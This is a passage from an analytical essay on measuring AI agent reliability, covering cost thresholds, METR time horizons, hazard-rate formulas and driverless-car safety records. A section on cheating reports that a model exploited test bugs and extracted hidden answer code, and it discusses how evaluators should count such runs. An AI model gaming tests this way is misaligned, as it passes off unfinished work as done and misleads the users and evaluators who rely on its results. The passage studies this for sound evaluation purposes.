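where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Agent A would score 1 overall, and agent B would score close to 0 if it made a very large number of attempts. With only five runs per task, B would score about 0.2, because chance makes some of its results look consistent. A model that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only next to a success rate.

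Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, while success rates rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at judging how often they would be right overall, and most coped well with broken tools. But results still often changed from run to run, and some models did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

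Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it gives the maximum score to a weak model that fails every time.

The results come from two sets of tasks with one scaffold each, so another scaffold might give different results. The researchers also turned off the random choice of tokens where they could, which they say may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The 2026 conference version is the better source for the consistency figures, because an earlier preprint had a mistake in its description of how they were calculated.

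Reliability needs its own measurements as long as models are imperfect, because two imperfect models with the same success rate can still differ in the way that agents A and B do. A sceptic may object that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

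If independent attempts succeed at an average rate m across a set of tasks, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, must lie between m^k and m. With an average of 50%, pass^10 can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The range is 35% to 90% for an average of 90%, and 90% to 99% for an average of 99%. The average is therefore a good guide to consistency for systems that almost never fail, but for a system that succeeds 90% of the time, testers still have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out how consistent it is. Even a 99% average applies only to the wordings and surroundings they tried.

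## Choosing the success rate that counts as routine

The bookkeeper's product got 71 of her 100 invoices right. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the other 29. If someone catches every wrong entry before the firm pays its bills, the product may still save her a lot of work. If the firm pays straight from the entries, 71% would be far too low.

### What a failure costs

Suppose a person charges $100 to reconcile a firm's supplier accounts for a month. An AI attempt costs $5, and a check that catches every failure costs $20. If the AI fails, the firm pays the person to do the job after all. When the AI's success rate is *s*, trying it first costs on average

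$5 + $20 + (1 − s) × $100

This is less than $100 whenever *s* is above 25%. More generally, trying the AI first saves money if its success rate is higher than the combined cost of an attempt and a check divided by the person's price.

Now suppose nobody checks, and each failure costs the firm $2,000 in wrong payments and penalties. Trying the AI then costs less than $100 only if *s* is above about 95%. The required success rate has changed even though the job and the system are the same, so no single rate can count as routine for every user, let alone for every task.

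Real checks also miss things. If the check misses one failure in ten, the firm needs a success rate of 74% instead of 25%.

| What happens to failures | Average cost of trying the AI first | Cheaper than the person above |
|---|---|---|
| The check catches all of them | $25 + (1 − s) × $100 | 25% |
| The check misses one in ten | $25 + (1 − s) × $290 | 74% |
| Nobody checks | $5 + (1 − s) × $2,000 | 95% |

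A firm that can buy the perfect check saves money by doing so until the success rate reaches about 98.9%, well above 95%. At 96%, for example, the job costs $29 with the check and $85 without it. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives a similar figure for some real work. The researcher's post says that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating (METR, 2026).

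The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking based on success rate. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports results from GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks at an average cost of $51.41 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.29. If checking were free, trying Opus 5.5 first would save money only if a person charged more than $428 for the task, compared with $149 for Carbon. If each check cost $100, these thresholds would rise to about $1,262 and $1,067, so Carbon's advantage shrinks as checking gets more expensive. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks, so trying one first would not be worthwhile there, however much a person charged.

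### Comparing the system with people

The example assumed that the person never fails. If she succeeds 97% of the time and her failures also cost $2,000 each, hiring her costs an average of $160 a job, including failures. An unchecked AI then becomes cheaper at a success rate of about 92%, even though it fails more than twice as often as she does.

A firm that bears its own losses may reasonably accept that. But if unpaid suppliers bear most of the loss, the firm's costs understate the harm, and its threshold will be too low. For work where mistakes hurt other people, a criterion should therefore also require the system to succeed at least as often as the people who do the job now.

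That human rate can be surprisingly low. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), skilled professionals attempted software and machine-learning tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) succeeded. The METR post says that many of the failures were unrelated to the task's difficulty, so 51% is probably lower than the professionals would manage in their ordinary jobs. A question writer needs a rate from people working under normal conditions, with their usual tools and colleagues.

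### Assisting a person and acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but unacceptable working on its own. The costs above support this, since at 90% the accounts cost $35 a month with the check and $205 without it. Rabanser and colleagues think AI coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

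They also suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a supervised pilot into production. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), turns this idea into a procedure for banks. It defines five levels of autonomy, from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act without approval inside limits enforced by software. A bank would state minimum guarantees for each agent, and an agent that failed a safety minimum could not get a profile, however well it did on average. A new model version or a new tool could void the profile.

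The draft also warns that if the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the agent isn't working under supervision. In the example, the firm would be paying for the $20 check without getting it, and would need the 95% success rate after all.

Engineers in other fields set far stricter minimums. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the industrial standard would take about 300,000 attempts without a dangerous failure. Anyone who sets such a minimum for an AI agent will therefore also need evidence from its design, such as software that blocks dangerous actions.

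### When one success is enough

Sometimes a failed attempt costs very little compared with what a success is worth. Suppose a mathematician would pay $10,000 for a proof that nobody has found, and each attempt costs $25, including a reliable check. Trying is worth the money if the success rate is above 0.25%. One valid proof is enough to show that AI has proved the theorem, however many attempts failed, but it isn't enough to show that AI can prove theorems like it.

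One success can also be enough to cause a disaster. If a system has a 0.1% chance of carrying out some attack and people try it 1,000 times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack. That success rate would be far too low for paying bills, but it could be enough for an intruder, who can ignore failed attempts and may need to get in only once.

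People who set safety thresholds therefore have good reason to put them far below routine performance. Suppose that a successful attack does $50 million of damage, that people make 100 attempts a year, and that a safeguard which stops them all costs $1 million a year. The safeguard is worth its cost once the success rate is above

$1 million / (100 × $50 million) = 0.02%

Testers would need about 15,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 5,000 attempts. They can rarely run that many, so they have to look for earlier signs, such as a model completing most of the steps of an attack.

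Low thresholds also have drawbacks. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would rank first if the three fields where the filters were active were excluded. An attacker's failed attempts may also set off an alarm or use up materials that are hard to replace, which makes a success rate of one in a thousand less dangerous than it would be if the attacker could keep trying freely.

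### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which uses a success rate of 50%. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

For the original version, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run much faster. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. On tasks with a continuous score, a model succeeded if it reached a level that represented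 human performance.

The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which it gives 80%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6. With that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

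A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can also be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

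The human times come from people who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore match what a new freelancer can do in two hours, but not what an experienced employee can do in that time.

### Why METR reports 50%

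METR uses 50% mainly because it is the easiest rate to estimate. The curve is steepest there, so an error in the measured success rate shifts the horizon least. The METR post estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of errors, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

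METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If a model's 80% horizon lies in that range, a small change in its success rate could therefore shift the horizon by many minutes.

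*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that "80% success" also has two meanings. It can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% average over random tasks of that length. The two are the same at 50%, but at 80% the unusually hard tasks lower the average. A firm that has to take whatever work arrives should use the average over random tasks.

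A firm cannot tell from any of these horizons which jobs it can safely hand over. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear rules for success, and according to the METR post, horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on those that needed judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

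Companies' records of their own work can help fill the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At the costs in the accounting example, trying an agent first would be well worth it for monitoring but would only break even for the code. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough because the companies' tasks and ways of judging success differ from METR's, but a company's own success rates are more relevant to forecasts about its research.

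### Can a formula turn a 50% horizon into a higher one?

If it could, a forecaster who needed 95% reliability could calculate the answer from METR's published figures. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple formula. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If T is the 50% horizon, then

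success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord's formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's original study. It did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which on the original set of tasks had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Put another way, it predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 94% of 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve gives 80%.

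One model can't refute the formula, particularly as METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An analysis by Gus Hamilton of all the models gives a stronger reason to reject it. He added a number, *k*, that lets the risk of failure change as the task goes on:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. Hamilton found that values of *k* clustered around 0.6 and were significantly below 1 for every model, which means that the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. In February 2026, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

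| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, *k* = 0.6 | 80% horizon, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

Even the corrected formula doesn't fit either model well. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained its short 80% horizon, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled and suggested that the data might be noisy.

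The risk of failure can also fall during a task without agents becoming more reliable as they work. Ord noted in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, even if the risk on each task is constant. The attempts that last longest would mostly be at the easier tasks.

The formulas differ even more at higher success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's formula is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. A forecaster who needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on tasks short enough for models to succeed 99% of the time.

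### Deciding what to do with cheating

Before anyone can calculate a success rate, they have to decide which runs succeeded. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

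| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Its tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

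For routine performance, cheating runs should count as failures. Someone who asked for a working program doesn't have one if the model only found a way past the tests. Suppose that in 100 attempts a system does the job properly 40 times, cheats 30 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 40%. Leaving out the cheating runs would raise it to 57%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 70%. An automatic check that the model has learned to fool would pass the 30 cheating runs, and each could then do as much harm as any other uncaught failure.

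Counting cheating as failure can still underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. This matters most for safety thresholds, where underestimating is the more dangerous error. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so testers should state clearly which methods the task forbids. They should also report how many runs broke the rules.

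## How long it takes to get from first success to routine performance

A forecaster who has chosen a success rate still has to estimate how long systems will take to get from a first success to that rate. On some tests, AI systems went from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything in about a year. In driving, 27 years passed between a famous demonstration and driverless taxis, and the company that runs those taxis took them off freeways in November 2026.

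### Tests that went from hard to easy in months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. During 2025 the best score on it rose from 2.0% to 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test. OpenAI's o3 alone raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

Tier 4 contains the hardest of these problems. It started with 50 in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. By May 2026 the best score had risen to 48%. In June the institute released a corrected set of 43 problems, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. Some of that last rise may come from the correction.

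Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar games, rose even faster. With the Standard harness, the best score was 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in early September.

These histories probably make the usual lag look too short. As Kwa and colleagues point out, people who build tests often pick tasks that current models fail, so the measurement may start just before models become able to do them. People also tend to cite the tests on which models improved quickly.

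Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, slowed near the end. The best score was already about 72% after o3 was released. Forecasters in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the result was 80.9%. An OpenAI audit later found that at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the full set, so they probably caused much of the shortfall.

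### From a 1995 minivan to driverless taxis

In July 1995 a minivan called Navlab 5 drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that a computer steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. The two researchers on board, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. They also had to steer when the program had trouble with low sun, shadows or new asphalt without lane markings.

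A car that steers itself 98% of the way, and needs a person for one mile in 57, still needs a person in the car on almost every trip. Pomerleau recalled that his group was then predicting fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, he thought commercial vehicles were still five or ten years away.

Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the cars passed a million driverless miles in January 2023. Weekly rides then grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million by early 2026 if that growth continued, but in November 2026 the company was giving a little over half a million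 rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. California alone had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Driverless driving is routine on the city streets where Waymo operates, although remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble. It is not yet routine on freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped all freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*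 that California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. More than 31 years after a computer steered a van across the country's highways, driverless cars still can't reliably handle highway construction zones.

The wait was long partly because few people were working on the problem. Jochem remembers only two groups in the world working on it in 1995, and the big companies joined after the US military's robot-car competitions of 2003 to 2007. The wait for driverless rides was 15 years if counted from 2007.

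### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Even a safe car needs a very long record to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how long. They treated each mile as an attempt, as a tester would treat each invoice. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 0.9999999891. To show with confidence C that a car does at least as well, it has to drive

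n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single death. At 95% confidence, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

| What the record has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
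| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's own figures therefore combine deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average drivers in the same places would have had about 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on city streets, but the human figures exclude freeways. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions in Sataua's article that the software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not apply to today's cars.

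A large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. If a fleet truly had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it was safer. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total through March at over 220 million miles. The fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter, and at that rate it could reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

### Estimating the lag from time horizons

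METR's time horizons offer a way to estimate the lag for software tasks. On the original task set, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes was 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon has to grow by that factor before a later model succeeds 80% of the time on the 289-minute tasks. If D is the time a horizon takes to double,

lag = D × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

A 10.7-fold gap is 3.4 doublings. Those doublings take about 14 months if horizons double every four months, as several 2026 estimates suggest, and about 24 months if they double every seven, as they did between 2019 and early 2025.

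The formula assumes that the horizons at both success rates double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, which supports the assumption for models up to early 2025. But the pace depends on the tasks. For models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because SWE-bench Verified's time estimates were too low for the easier problems.

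Only one check is possible so far. o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had one of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's revised task set, so the 50% horizon passed three hours between those releases. The 80% horizon reached 3 hours 6 minutes with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. The lag was therefore about 9 to 13 months, a little shorter than the 14 months predicted from four-month doublings and much shorter than 24.

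Changes to the test make this check less reliable than it looks. GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. If Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach three hours, in November 2025, the lag shrinks to between 6 and 9 months. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put GPT-5 at 2 hours 51 minutes on the updated tasks, also below three hours.

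The 14-month prediction was probably too long because Opus 4.5 had an unusually wide gap between its horizons. A fivefold gap is typical of the models in the original study, and it gives a lag of 9 months if horizons double every four months.

A higher standard takes longer. The next table uses METR's curve with its average steepness, β = 0.6.

| Success rate required | Doublings after 50% | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
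|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 3.7 | 15 months | 26 months |
| 95% | 4.9 | 20 months | 34 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 31 months | 54 months |

The figures above 80% are extrapolations. They also count from a 50% success rate, and a first success usually comes earlier. On the same curve, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is 4.9 doublings short of 50%, so going from 5% to 95% would take 39 months at the faster pace and 69 months at the slower one.

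On this curve, the bookkeeper's product, which gets 71% of invoices right, would reach 95% after about 3.4 doublings, or 14 to 24 months. But nobody has shown that invoices follow the same pattern as METR's software tasks, and FrontierMath Tier 4 did not. Scores on it rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, while the curve predicts nearly four years even at the faster pace. Its problems may be closer together in difficulty than METR's tasks, or AI may be improving faster at mathematics.

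### Why some tasks take so much longer

The best-supported explanation is that the acceptable failure rate is far lower for some tasks than for others. Models cut their failure rate about 40-fold, or just over five halvings, when they went from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. If every mile that the 1995 researchers steered by hand would otherwise have ended in a crash, the program's crash rate had to fall about 9,000-fold, or 13 halvings, to match that of American drivers. If only one in ten of those miles would have ended in a crash, it still needed ten halvings. The regulator's standard is stricter still, because California banned the cars from freeways after incidents that, according to Waymo, caused no injuries or collisions.

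There is also direct evidence that rare cases cause failures. The program failed on unmarked asphalt and in low sun in 1995, and construction zones stopped the freeway service twice in 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that cars kept entering active construction zones after Waymo made corrections in May. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". His explanation is an expert opinion, though the repeated failures are documented. Progress on an invoice system could stall in the same way if its last few percent of errors came from suppliers with very unusual bills.

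Progress is probably also faster when a program can score the work, because developers can then train a model on millions of attempts. The fast cases all have automatic scoring. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, has much cleaner feedback than real research does. This is only a correlation, but Kwa and colleagues found something that complicates it. They rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, yet improved at about the same pace on both. If that holds generally, messiness delays routine performance without stopping progress towards it. This may not apply to work that nobody can check easily, because a program scored the study's messy tasks too.

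Developers also optimise their models for well-known tests. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has measured how much of the speed comes from this, and SWE-bench scores still fell short of the forecast. Revenue is some evidence that the gains weren't confined to tests. Forecasters in the same survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But customers may still be paying for help that they check, and agents' consistency has risen much more slowly than their success rates.

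Physical surroundings may slow progress, but this is mostly conjecture. The idea is plausible because cars gain experience in real time. The hundred cars in RAND's example would cover about 22 million miles in a year, while each of the networks that learned Slay the Spire 2 practised on more than a billion decisions. But driving differs from mathematics in its surroundings, its tolerance of failure and its rare cases, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference matters. A better comparison would be between a physical task where mistakes do little harm, such as folding laundry, and an office task where they are serious, such as paying bills that nobody checks. If robots folded laundry routinely before firms could safely leave bills to AI, tolerance of failure would look more important than physical surroundings.

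## Setting thresholds so that forecasts change early

Suppose a party-planning company wants to know whether AI products will be able to do its ordinary work by the end of 2028. It could ask whether, by then, a product on public sale will have organised at least 45 of 50 children's parties under the trial rules set out earlier. The company puts the chance at 30%. A product is unlikely to pass that trial by luck, so the company could trust a "yes". But if the company needs 18 months to retrain its staff, a "yes" in October 2028 would come far too late.

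A video of one successful party would probably appear much sooner, but it would hardly change the forecast. The company needs a threshold that a product will either meet or miss while there is still time to retrain people, and the result has to change the forecast enough to matter.

### Two ways to move a threshold earlier

The company can keep the task and accept a lower success rate, such as 25 of 50 whole parties. Or it can keep the rate at 45 of 50 and make the task easier, for example by asking the product only to send invitations and track replies. On METR's curve for software tasks, systems pass 50% about 15 to 26 months before they pass 90%, though nobody has shown that party planning follows that curve.

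How early a forecast changes can depend on which success rate the threshold uses. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on 69 tasks in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got every step right in 18.5% of its attempts. It completed 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and it passed 56.8% of the individual steps. It has therefore passed a 50% threshold for individual steps, but not for whole tasks.

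A low overall success rate can come entirely from the easier tasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts at making programs faster, while no model exceeded 8.8% on tasks that change a program release by release. A model could meet an overall threshold of 20% without any progress on the release tasks, so the criterion should require a separate success rate for each kind of task.

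An easier task may leave out whatever makes the full one hard. Driverless cars, for example, became routine on city streets while they still could not handle construction zones on freeways. If the company suspects that products will struggle most with ordering food within a budget, its easier version should keep that part and leave out the invitations.

### How far each result would move the forecast

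The company's forecast is 30%, and a product might meet any of three thresholds by June 2027. The first is one published example of a successful party, which is 95% likely anyway and would raise the forecast only to 31%. The second is organising 43 of 50 parties, which is only 5% likely but would raise the forecast to 95%. The third is organising 25 of 50, which is 50% likely and would raise the forecast to 50%.

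The company also needs to know what to think if a threshold is missed. Let *p* be today's forecast, *q* the chance of meeting the threshold, and *p₁* and *p₀* the forecasts after a hit and a miss. Today's forecast has to be the average of the two later ones, weighted by their chances:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

so

p₀ = (p − q × p₁) / (1 − q)

For 25 of 50 parties, that gives (30% − 0.5 × 50%) / 0.5, or 10%. The average movement, counting both rises and falls as positive, is q(p₁ − p) + (1 − q)(p − p₀), which simplifies to 2q(p₁ − p).

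| Result by June 2027 | Chance | Forecast if met | Forecast if missed | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One published success | 95% | 31% | 11% | 1.9 points |
| 25 of 50 parties | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20 points |
| 43 of 50 parties | 5% | 95% | 26.6% | 6.5 points |

The middle threshold moves the forecast about three times as far as near-complete success and ten times as far as the demonstration. The best possible threshold would have a 30% chance of being met and would settle the question completely, moving the forecast by an average of 42 points.

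Misses account for exactly half of the average movement in every row, so forecasts have to respond to them too. Suppose a forecaster plans to go to 50% if a product organises 25 parties and to stay at 30% if none does. Those plans average 40%, so either her forecast today is too low or she should lower it after a miss. If she keeps ignoring misses, her forecasts will gradually rise whatever happens.

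Forecasters can also use the formula to spot impossible plans. If a threshold has a 50% chance of being met, meeting it can't raise a 30% forecast above 60%, because the forecast after a miss would then have to be negative.

### What makes a question informative

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how informative real questions are for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about earlier events that would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen.

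The institute measures informativeness by the uncertainty a question is expected to remove. The uncertainty in a forecast *x* is its entropy,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a question is H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀). On this measure, the party thresholds would remove about 1% of the uncertainty for one success, 17% for 25 of 50, and 8% for 43 of 50.

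McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best popular one removed 0.28%. Real questions about a distant event are evidently far less informative than the invented question with a threshold of 25 parties.

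These are small samples, and the ratings record only how eight people expected to change their minds. But in the interviews, experts tended to make the mistake of proposing dramatic, unlikely events, even though the interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance. The question writers sometimes had to loosen thresholds or drop conditions to make an event more likely.

A separate project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between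 the groups. The worried group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to propose smaller questions relevant to 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved when each smaller question was answered. Even the three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. The answer to a question that sounds relevant may therefore have little effect on what people believe.

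The choice of measure also affects which threshold looks best. Suppose the forecast is 30%. A result that is 5% likely and would settle the question moves the forecast 7 points on average, while a result that is 50% likely and would move the forecast to either 38% or 22% moves it 8 points on average. Measured by entropy, however, the rare result is about four times as informative. Someone who needs near-certainty before acting should prefer the entropy measure, but average movement is easier to explain and is good enough for ruling out weak thresholds.

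### Writing the updates down beforehand

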